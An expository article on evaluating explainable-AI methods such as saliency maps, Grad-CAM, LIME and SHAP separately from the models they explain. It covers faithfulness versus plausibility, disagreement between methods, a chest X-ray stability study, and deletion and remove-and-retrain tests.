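# Evaluating explainable AI methods in phases, separately from the model they explain

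## What an explanation method is, and what can be evaluated

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for showing people why a model produced its output. It is needed mostly for deep neural networks, whose outputs depend on millions of numerical parameters that mean nothing when read individually. A hospital or bank may want to know more about such a model than how often it is right. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the class the model had to predict. A model that uses this number can score well on test data from the same source but fail on new patients, and its test accuracy would not reveal the problem. A list of the features behind each prediction would reveal it, provided that the list is correct. Evidence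 that the model is accurate does not establish this, so the list has to be evaluated separately.

Four things are easy to confuse. The model, written f, is the trained system, which takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns an output f(x), such as the label "wolf" with a score. The explanation method is a procedure that takes the model and the input and works out something about how the model turned that input into its output. The explanation is what the procedure returns, for instance a heatmap laid over the photograph. The fourth is the person who reads the heatmap and draws a conclusion, which may not follow from it. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, write e for the method and e(f(x)) for the explanation of one output. As the nesting shows, flaws in f and flaws in e both end up in the same explanation.

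Much of the literature uses "explanation" for both the procedure and its product. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reserves "explanation" for the procedure and uses "explanans" for the product. Some models, such as a short decision tree, are simple enough to serve as their own explanation, so f and e are the same. The methods below all work on models that are already trained.

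### How four common methods produce their scores

Most explanations of image and tabular classifiers are attributions, which score each input feature for its part in the output. When the features are pixels, the attribution is a saliency map, usually shown as a heatmap.

The gradient saliency map is the oldest of the four methods. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduces it with a simple case. If a model computed its score for "wolf" as a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far more complex, but near any one image it can be approximated by a weighted sum whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives. The method takes their absolute values and, for a colour image, keeps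 the largest value across each pixel's colour channels. The brighter a pixel is in the map, the more a slight change to it would move the score.

Such maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes, and Grad-CAM works at a coarser level to avoid this. A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are closest to object parts. For a class with score y and feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, the procedure has three steps:

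1. Compute the derivative of y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the derivatives over each map Aₖ to get a single weight αₖ for it.
3. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative values to zero: ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).

For the standard networks VGG and AlexNet, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software then stretches to the size of the image. Grad-CAM can separate a cat from a dog in the same photograph, but it cannot show whether a detail as small as a single whisker mattered.

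LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit, and LIME limits the number of patches used to keep the result short. The weights of the linear model are the attribution. For text, LIME uses words instead of patches. It cannot explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia photographs "retro", because no single patch is responsible for the label.

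SHAP borrows its rule from the Shapley value, a formula in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the version of Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the players are the features, and the payoff is the gap between the model's output for this input and its average output. Start from the average, reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change that it brings to the expected output. Because the credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. For a model with M features, the score of feature i is

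φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

Suppose, for example, that a model outputs 1 when two yes-or-no features are both "yes", and 0 otherwise, and each feature is "yes" half the time, independently of the other. The average output is 1/4. For an input with two "yes" values, revealing the first feature raises the expected output to 1/2, a gain of 1/4, and revealing the second raises it to 1, a gain of 1/2. Reversing the order swaps the gains, so each feature's average gain, its SHAP value, is 3/8. The average output plus the two SHAP values equals the model's output for this input: 1/4 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 1. This holds for exact SHAP values in general. For a linear model with independent features,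 a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Computing exact SHAP values is impractical with many features, because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate them, for example with a weighted regression much like LIME's, and commonly assume that the features are independent.

These procedures measure different things about the same output. A gradient map shows how the output responds to tiny changes in pixels, LIME shows how it responds to the removal of whole patches, and SHAP shows how features contribute to its difference from an average case. For one photograph, the score for "wolf" can barely change when any single pixel is altered slightly, but fall sharply when the animal is greyed out. Two heatmaps can therefore disagree even if both were computed correctly.

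All four methods give local explanations, which each explain a single output. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, and Nauta and colleagues write it as e(f), without the x. Simonyan and colleagues presented both kinds in the same paper. Besides the saliency map for a given photograph, they generated an artificial image that maximizes a class's score, with a penalty on extreme pixel values, to show what the network had learned about that class. The distinction matters for evaluation because a local explanation can be accurate for its own case but misleading about others. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter around one input may not matter globally.

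### Faithful, plausible, stable, useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier papers had often merged. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which can be checked by comparing it with what a person, often an expert, expects to see. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and the standard example is an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues.

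"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. For a husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. That explanation is faithful because the snow produced the output, but it is implausible because nobody who knows the animals would identify them by the ground. Most readers would accept a heatmap that highlighted the muzzle and ears instead, even though it would be false.

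Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. There was no comparison group, so some of the change may come from looking at the pictures a second time, but that alone probably doesn't explain a change this large. The muzzle heatmap would presumably have had the opposite effect. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

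Evaluators can easily adopt their own idea of a good explanation as the standard for judging one. Selvaraju and colleagues count locating the object that the label names among the marks of a good visual explanation, although they also test faithfulness separately. The snow map fails the localization standard because it is faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues knew what a correct explanation should show because they had planted the flaw, but evaluators rarely have that knowledge in practice. Without it, someone who sees highlighted snow cannot tell whether the model relies on snow or the method has put the scores in the wrong place. This is the blame problem, the difficulty of telling whether the explanation method or something else caused a poor result. One way around it is to compare the explanation with a reference answer, an attribution that serves as the standard. Researchers get reference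 answers either by constructing a case where they know what the model uses or by asking experts to mark what they would look at, though comparing an explanation with experts' marks again tests its plausibility.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, describes the usual test, which takes two similar inputs that get the same output and checks that their explanations are similar too. People have to choose one measure of similarity for the inputs and another for the explanations. High stability proves little by itself, because a method that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would be perfectly stable.

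The last of the four qualities, usefulness, is how much an explanation improves what a person does with the model, such as whether a doctor catches more of its errors or an engineer repairs it sooner. Usefulness does not prove that an explanation has the other qualities, as a fictional example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In their example, a method for text highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Conversely, a faithful explanation with hundreds of weighted features may help nobody.

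Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose some information, and nearly every method fails on some input. The practical question is how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

The names vary a good deal from one work to the next.

| Term | What it describes | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Accuracy about what the model does | "Correctness" in Nauta and colleagues; "fidelity" in Dembinsky and colleagues and in Stumpf and colleagues |
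| Plausibility | Agreement with what a person expects | "Coherence" in Nauta and colleagues; "persuasiveness" |
| Stability | Little change under changes that should not matter | "Continuity" for similar inputs, "consistency" for identical ones; "robustness" |
| Usefulness | Improvement in what a person does with the model | "Utility"; "AI-human team performance" in Stumpf and colleagues |

Two of these terms can mislead. "Fidelity" sometimes means only that a simple stand-in model gives the same outputs as the original, which it could do for different reasons. In Lundberg and Lee, "consistency" means that a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more, rather than anything about repeated runs.

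### Three kinds of evaluation

The most widely used division of evaluation methods comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers were relying on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the alternatives by the people and tasks involved.

Application-grounded evaluation means experiments with people within a real application. If a method is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, it should be tested by doctors making diagnoses with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow experiments in which experts do a simpler or partial version of the task, which saves time and makes volunteers easier to find. They recommend measuring, as a baseline, how much human-written explanations help other people with the same task.

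Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real people on a simplified task that keeps the essentials of the real one. Lay people can take part, so experiments are cheaper and can be larger. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. In the prediction task, they have to predict the model's actual output, even when it is wrong.

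In functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher measures explanation quality with a formally defined proxy, such as the number of features in an explanation, instead of running experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or proxy being used. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

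Later papers often describe the three-level scheme imprecisely. Dembinsky and colleagues name only two categories in their text, "human-grounded" and "functionality-grounded", though their diagram keeps three levels. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, restricts human-grounded evaluation more or less to lay people. The original scheme allows lay participants but does not require them, and its headings separate the two human categories by task. The boundary between these two categories is not sharp, since a study in which radiologists read a shortened set of scans would still count as application-grounded.

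A division by setting is easier to apply to the evidence. A machine-centred check is a test that a computer can run without human participants, which closely matches functionally grounded evaluation. It includes comparisons with regions that experts drew beforehand, because nobody takes part in the test. A human-centred check tests what people understand, believe or do when they receive explanations under controlled conditions. It covers human-grounded evaluation and the case of the radiologists with their shortened set. A deployment check requires the real task with its real users and data. It covers the strictest application-grounded experiments and also observation of systems already in use, which Doshi-Velez and Kim, who wrote about experiments, did not list.

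Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, the type of evaluation should match the claim. For example, a paper claiming that a method leads to better diagnoses should include an experiment on diagnosis or a closely related task.

### What researchers actually do

For years, most papers fell far short of that rule. Nauta and colleagues searched twelve leading computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three supported the method with anecdotal evidence alone, typically a few examples that looked reasonable and that the researchers may have picked for that reason. One in five ran an evaluation with users. These figures describe a young field and don't cover papers after 2020, but later complaints are similar. Stefanowski cites a review of 381 XAI papers in which only 5% explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation of the methods, and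 he finds that automatic measures still dominate and human evaluation is underused.

The supply of metrics has grown. The VXAI review screened 1,459 papers and kept 362 that proposed a new metric or a variant of one, which yielded more than 400 metrics. It sorts them into 41 groups by what they compute. Eighteen groups directly target faithfulness and twelve target plausibility. The review excludes experiments with people, so its plausibility metrics are automatic stand-ins for human judgement. The largest group, comparison with a dataset that includes reference answers, draws on 119 publications, while eight groups rest on one each. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for what counts as good, so a score often supports little more than the claim that one method beats another.

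The list of properties is even longer. At the Dagstuhl seminar, the philosopher Timo Speith reported nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI systems across 160 publications. Stumpf and colleagues present this as a preliminary result, and Speith stressed that many of the terms overlap or mean the same thing, so the number of distinct properties must be much smaller.

Part of the confusion comes from treating a property and its measurement as one thing. Faithfulness is a property, and the drop in a model's score after someone blanks out the highlighted pixels is one of many metrics for it. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) draws on eleven surveys and finds that researchers often introduce metrics without stating which property they are measuring, and seldom discuss disagreements between metrics for the same property. A good result on one property also can't substitute for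 a good result on another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, treats faithfulness, stability and usefulness to people as different quantities and assumes that none of them subsumes the rest.

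## Why the explanation method needs its own evaluation

The case for testing explanation methods separately from models rests on three premises:

1. A model's accuracy is no evidence that an explanation of its output is true.
2. Different explanation methods give conflicting accounts of the same output.
3. A false but convincing explanation can do harm.

If these three premises hold, people who rely on an explanation need evidence about the method that produced it as well as the model. The premise about accuracy is nearly a matter of logic, but the other two are empirical and need qualifying.

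### What accuracy leaves open

The explanation method does not affect the model's measured accuracy. If a hospital replaced its heatmap software with a program that highlights random patches, the model's accuracy would stay the same.

A model's high accuracy doesn't show which features it uses, so an explanation can name the right features for the task and still be false of the model. Suppose columns A and B of a dataset hold the same value in every row. One model reads only A, another reads only B, and their outputs match in every case. An explanation that correctly says the first model uses A would be false of the second.

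Something similar happens with real data. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares the three features with the highest attribution in pairs of models that make the same predictions. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of the pairs differed in at least one of the three, and 8.0% had none in common. One comparison used 200 people from a census dataset for whom logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, made the same prediction. The top three features differed for 99.5% of them. If sex is among the top three for only one of the models, a fairness audit may flag that model and pass the other, although both gave the person the same result. The paper attributes the disagreement to real differences between the models rather than to sampling error, but the size of the disagreement still depends on whether the attributions are right.

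### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction. Twenty-one said they had often found that the results disagreed in some way.

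The 84% is therefore a share of 25 interviewees and does not measure how often two explanations disagree. Later papers have overstated it. For example, Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, present it as the share of "users" in a large study. The sample was small, and Krishna and colleagues recruited participants through mailing lists for explainable machine learning, whose members probably notice such conflicts more than most people.

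The interviews also showed what practitioners count as a disagreement. Of the 25 interviewed, 24 thought the raw scores of different methods can't be compared, because a LIME weight and a SHAP value are different quantities. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six metrics. Suppose one method lists the main reasons for a refused loan as salary, debt and age, and another lists debt, salary and postcode. The lists share two of their three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. No feature holds the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0. Two other metrics also require the features to push the output in the same direction, and the last two compare the order of a whole set of features rather than just the top few.

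Krishna and colleagues then applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. LIME and KernelSHAP (Lundberg and Lee's regression-based estimate of SHAP values) work by altering the input. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the input).

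The results varied widely with the type of data. The tabular dataset COMPAS describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models had to predict whether a risk score had rated each defendant high or low. For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement was bound to look better, because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, and two lists of five picked at random from seven would agree on 71% of their entries on average. The methods disagreed severely on news articles, where each word is a feature. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words held the same position in both rankings.

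On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001, or almost none. Some of that contrast must come from the size of the features, because two heatmaps can highlight the same animal and still rank its thousands of pixels quite differently. Krishna and colleagues also found somewhat less disagreement with more lenient metrics.

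In a follow-up study, 25 people, 12 of them from the original interviews, compared pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition rewards plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who said they encountered such conflicts in their own work, seven used rules of thumb, five had no clear way of settling them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

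### When both explanations are right

Two heatmaps can differ without contradicting each other, because the methods that produced them may measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces much of the disagreement to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as how a method defines a feature's absence and what it compares the input with.

This can happen with SHAP. In the earlier example, the model reads only A, and B always equals A in the data. If both are "yes" half the time, and the model outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", its average output is 1/2. For an input with two "yes" values, the output is 1, so the scores must add up to the remaining 1/2. One version of SHAP fills in an unknown feature with values drawn at random, ignoring what the known features imply about it. Revealing B then changes nothing, so A gets the full 1/2 and B gets 0. Another version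 takes the known features into account. Revealing B now also reveals A, so whichever feature comes first gets the full 1/2. Averaged over both orders, A and B get 1/4 each.

Both calculations are correct. Ignoring the correlation shows which inputs the model uses, while respecting it shows which inputs carry information about the output. *GRANITE* (2026) gives a similar case with numerical features, in which one feature enters the model as the term 2x₄. Filling in features independently attributes just that term to x₄, but respecting its correlation with another feature adds a curved component that the model does not apply to x₄. A bank checking whether its model uses a protected characteristic needs the calculation that ignores the correlation, and the other would mislead it.

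Two explanation methods conflict only when their outputs are incompatible answers to the same question, in which case at least one must be wrong. If the outputs answer different questions, the reader has to know which question each one answers, and a heatmap doesn't show that. In either case, the reader can't take a method's output on trust.

Agreement between explanation methods does not show that they are correct. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which compares explanation settings for flood detection from radar images, treats strong disagreement as a warning sign but notes that methods in close agreement can be wrong together. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, but they used the same patches and the same basic procedure for removing them. If removing patches makes the model behave strangely, both methods will pick up the same error.

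### What a false explanation can cost

Experiments that control the explanations people see provide the direct evidence of harm. In *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), 160 people classified buildings by architectural style with no help, with AI advice alone, or with advice plus correct or incorrect explanations. Incorrect explanations lowered performance even though the advice they accompanied was correct. People who had read them also did worse when they later classified buildings on their own. These explanations were incorrect about architecture, but such an explanation can still be faithful to a model that has learned something false. The experiment therefore shows the harm of false content rather than of unfaithfulness.

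Another danger is wrong advice that comes with an explanation. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Their accuracy was 0.357 without recommendations and 0.262 when they saw incorrect recommendations with explanations listing the features behind them. The incorrect recommendations must account for some of that fall, but the other types of explanation showed no significant difference in accuracy. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general problem as the "white box paradox", in which explanations meant to help people judge a model's advice can persuade them to trust advice that is wrong. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that an unfaithful explanation can also make people reject a good output.

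Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, came closest to testing faithfulness itself. They showed 200 people explanations of a simulated classifier. Because they had written the classifier's rule, they could set exactly how correct the explanations were. People predicted the classifier's decisions less well when the highlighted region overlapped the true one by 70% or 55% than when it overlapped fully. At 85% the result was inconclusive. Large errors in an explanation therefore reduce understanding, at least in this artificial task, but small ones may not. This gives evaluators less reason to pursue small gains on faithfulness metrics, though they still need to find out whether a method is badly wrong.

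### Testing the parts, then the whole

In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) criticize researchers for treating an explanation system as a single block when its parts have different functions. The model and the algorithm that extracts information from it are technical, while the heatmaps, charts and interfaces that present the information are social. Communication protocols connect the two, for example by letting a user ask a follow-up question.

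A developer can separately change how LIME forms its patches, generates the altered copies or fits the linear model. If users do badly in a study with a LIME heatmap, the cause could be any of these parts or the heatmap's colours. Sokol and Vogt therefore want each part tested by itself before the parts are tested together, as in software engineering.

They also separate two qualities that a single overall test would mix up. An explanation is correct or incorrect about the model, and its delivery is effective or ineffective for the person who receives it. The husky that a classifier mistook for a wolf because of the snow can illustrate all four combinations:

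| | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | A clear heatmap highlights the snow, and the reader sees that the model is relying on it | The heatmap highlights the snow in colours so faint that the reader misses it |
| **Incorrect** | A clear heatmap highlights the muzzle, and the reader concludes that the model recognizes animals | The heatmap highlights scattered specks, and the reader ignores it |

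Sokol and Vogt call an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous and harmful, and a correct but ineffective one a wasted effort. The grid shows why user studies alone are not enough. A study might find that people understood the heatmap, liked it and trusted the model more, but it could find the same for the muzzle heatmap as for the snow heatmap. Sokol and Vogt cite a 1978 psychology experiment in which people waiting to use a copy machine often let someone go first who gave an empty reason. An explanation can likewise raise trust without containing any information. A purely computational test would not detect an ineffective explanation, because it would give the clear snow heatmap and the faint one the same score.

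Sokol and Vogt also expect their division to save work. A researcher with a new algorithm for a familiar type of explanation would only have to test the algorithm, since earlier studies would already have tested that type with people. Researchers would run user studies only for new types of explanation and new ways of presenting them. When a model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation, the explanation is guaranteed to be correct, so researchers only need to test it with people.

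This is too optimistic in places. Sokol and Vogt themselves stress that user study results often fail to carry over from one setting to another, so relying on old studies for a new algorithm is risky. A hospital could not assume that a type of explanation that helped loan officers would help radiologists. Sokol and Vogt also report that even transparent models can mislead people, who tend to assume that the feature at the top of a decision tree is the most important. Their framework is also a proposal, which they did not test on a working system.

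### An objection from chest X-rays

Programmers can test a component by itself by giving it made-up inputs. An explanation method is harder to isolate because one of its inputs is a model. If the quality of its explanations depends on the model, the method may not have a single level of quality that holds across models.

Elangovan and Ting, researchers at Singapore's public health service, make a version of this argument in a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They object to claims that a model has stable explanations when the researcher has tried only one explanation method. They argue that stability is a property of the model and method together, which would mean that it can't be attributed to either one alone.

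Elangovan and Ting used three standard image networks, DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3, already trained to classify everyday photographs. They trained each to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. For the first ten passes through the training data, they adjusted only the final classifying layers. For the next ten, they also fine-tuned the earlier layers. They then compared the saliency maps from the eighth pass with those from the nineteenth.

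Both explanation methods are variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM gives every cell of a feature map its own weight instead of one weight for the whole map, and Grad-CAM++ calculates the weights with higher-order derivatives. For each heatmap, Elangovan and Ting marked the region where the scaled score exceeded 0.2, then divided the overlap between the earlier and later regions by the total area they covered. The result is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions with no overlap. The comparison used the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points.

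| | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.699 | 0.519 | 0.777 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.690 | 0.383 | 0.643 | 0.57 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Inception has the most stable maps under LayerCAM, while DenseNet does under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a "complete architectural reversal" of the ranking, but only these two models change places. ResNet comes last under both methods, overall and in each of the five classes.

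Splitting up the six scores shows how much depends on the particular pair of network and method. If model and method contributed independently, each score would equal the network's mean plus a fixed amount for the method. LayerCAM's scores average 0.047 above the overall mean, so DenseNet would score 0.694 + 0.047 = 0.741 with LayerCAM. It actually scores 0.699, and the remainder of −0.042 is specific to this pair. None of the six remainders is larger in magnitude. Measured by squared deviations from the overall mean, differences between networks account for about 82% of the variation, differences between methods for 13% and the remainders for 5%. Because most of the variation follows the model, the scores fit fairly well with the view that the paper's title rejects.

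Small remainders could still reverse the order of DenseNet and Inception because their means are less than 0.02 apart. The reversal also depends heavily on one disease. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with 141 of the 3,354 test images, contributes more than half of every overall score. Under LayerCAM, the other four classes together slightly favour DenseNet, so Inception's lead comes entirely from tuberculosis. Without the class weights, that lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting classify as negligible.

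However, averages can hide strong effects of pairing a particular network with a particular explanation method. On COVID-19 images, DenseNet's score is nearly the same with both methods, 0.825 and 0.818, while Inception's falls from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting imagine a hospital that approves a model based on LayerCAM results and later shows its radiologists Grad-CAM++ maps. With Inception and COVID-19 images, the hospital would have learned little from the LayerCAM results about what its radiologists would see. The experiment covered only two closely related methods, and methods that work on different principles, such as LIME, might well produce larger effects.

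A more basic problem is that the overlap scores may not measure stability. A stable method gives similar maps after changes that should not matter, and fine-tuning is not obviously such a change. It altered the networks throughout, and Inception's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, rose from 0.767 to 0.965. Comparing only correctly classified images keeps the answers fixed, but a network can reach the same answer from different evidence after fine-tuning, in which case a faithful map should change. ResNet's low scores could therefore mean that its maps are unreliable or that the maps reflect a change in its reasoning, and the overlap scores cannot distinguish the two.

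### What "separately" can mean

The objection does rule out one version of the case for separate evaluation, in which a method is certified as good for every model. Even if the particular pairing of method and model adds little to the scores in the X-ray experiment, LayerCAM's score on DenseNet would have been a poor guide to its score on ResNet. Elangovan and Ting also note that rankings of explanation methods shift between models and datasets in large benchmarks.

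But a result can depend on the model and still measure the explanation method. If a blood test misses more cases in children than in adults, its makers report an error rate for each group. Examining a patient would not reveal those rates. Elangovan and Ting's own recommendations fit this approach. They want researchers who make general claims about explanations to use at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. They also want makers of medical AI to name their explanation method when they apply for approval, and to validate again if they change it.

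An explanation method therefore needs to be evaluated with its own evidence, on a specific kind of model and with specific settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* describes how a single method can give conflicting explanations when only its baseline changes. A researcher can test whether the regions that Grad-CAM++ highlights, when applied to the last convolutional layer of a DenseNet trained on chest X-rays, are the ones that determine the network's score for pneumonia. The network's accuracy doesn't show whether they are, and the result may be different for an Inception network, so "Is Grad-CAM++ faithful?" is too broad a question to answer.

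## Computational tests without a known answer

Evaluators can't check a heatmap against the pixels that the model actually used, because they don't know which pixels those were. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, note that anyone who knew what was important to the model would have no need to estimate it. Researchers can construct cases with a reference answer, but a hospital's own pneumonia model has no such answer to check against.

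When the correct explanation of a model is unknown, evaluators check things that should hold if an explanation is faithful. Removing the features it ranks highest should change the model's output. The explanation should stay much the same after a tiny change to the input, and it should change substantially when evaluators erase what the model has learned. Each check relies on a further assumption about the model, and an explanation can pass or fail because that assumption is false.

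### Removing the highlighted features

A deletion test ranks the features of one input by attribution, highest first, and replaces them in that order with an uninformative value, such as grey or a blur. The deletion curve plots the model's output f(xₖ) against k, where xₖ is the input after k replacements. A good ranking should make the curve fall early, so a smaller area under it is better. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better, and both tests need only the model's outputs to score a ranking.

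Deletion tests can mislead even on a tiny model. Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), which returns the larger input, and deleting a feature sets it to 0. At the point (1, 1), deleting either feature alone leaves the output at 1, because the other input is still 1. Deleting both changes the output to 0. An evaluator who deleted one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the output.

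Adding a third feature, x₃, that the model ignores shows how this affects the scores. The table lists the output at the start and after each of three steps, along with the average, a simple stand-in for the area under the curve.

| Ranking | Deletion | Average (low is good) | Insertion | Average (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
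| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

Deletion doesn't distinguish a ranking that starts with the useless feature from one that starts with x₁. Insertion gives the top score to a ranking that puts the useless feature above x₂. Separating all three rankings requires both tests. Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy, since a wolf's ears and its muzzle might each be enough for the label. A deletion curve that falls slowly can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the model can still rely on another sufficient feature.

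A related metric, infidelity, also takes the size of the scores into account. Suppose someone subtracts a perturbation δ from the input. Attribution scores g predict that the output will fall by δ·g, while the actual fall is f(x) − f(x − δ). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two:

INFD = E[ (δ·g − (f(x) − f(x − δ)))² ].

For a linear model, scores equal to the weights bring infidelity to zero. For the max function at (1, 1), no scores can bring it to zero if the perturbations include deleting x₁, deleting x₂ and deleting both. The exact SHAP values, with 0 standing for an absent feature, are 1/2 each. If the evaluator makes the three deletions equally often, SHAP has an infidelity of 1/6. Scores of 1/3 each have a lower infidelity of 1/9, though they don't add up to the output. If the evaluator deleted only one feature at a time, the best scores would be 0 and 0. The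 choice of perturbations partly determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity.

Deletion also produces images unlike any in the model's training data. On an X-ray, for instance, a black patch looks like air rather than missing information. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task therefore remained, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

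A steep deletion curve is informative only when compared with a control, such as removing the same number of pixels in random order. If the output falls faster when pixels are removed in ranked order, the highlighted pixels affect this model's output more than others do, at least for that replacement value. If it doesn't, the test doesn't support the ranking, but it may have missed important features because other features carry the same information.

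### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues responded to the unfamiliar images with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each altered dataset, five times to average out chance.
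4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the ranking.

They ran this on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network. None of the three beat a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the model. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

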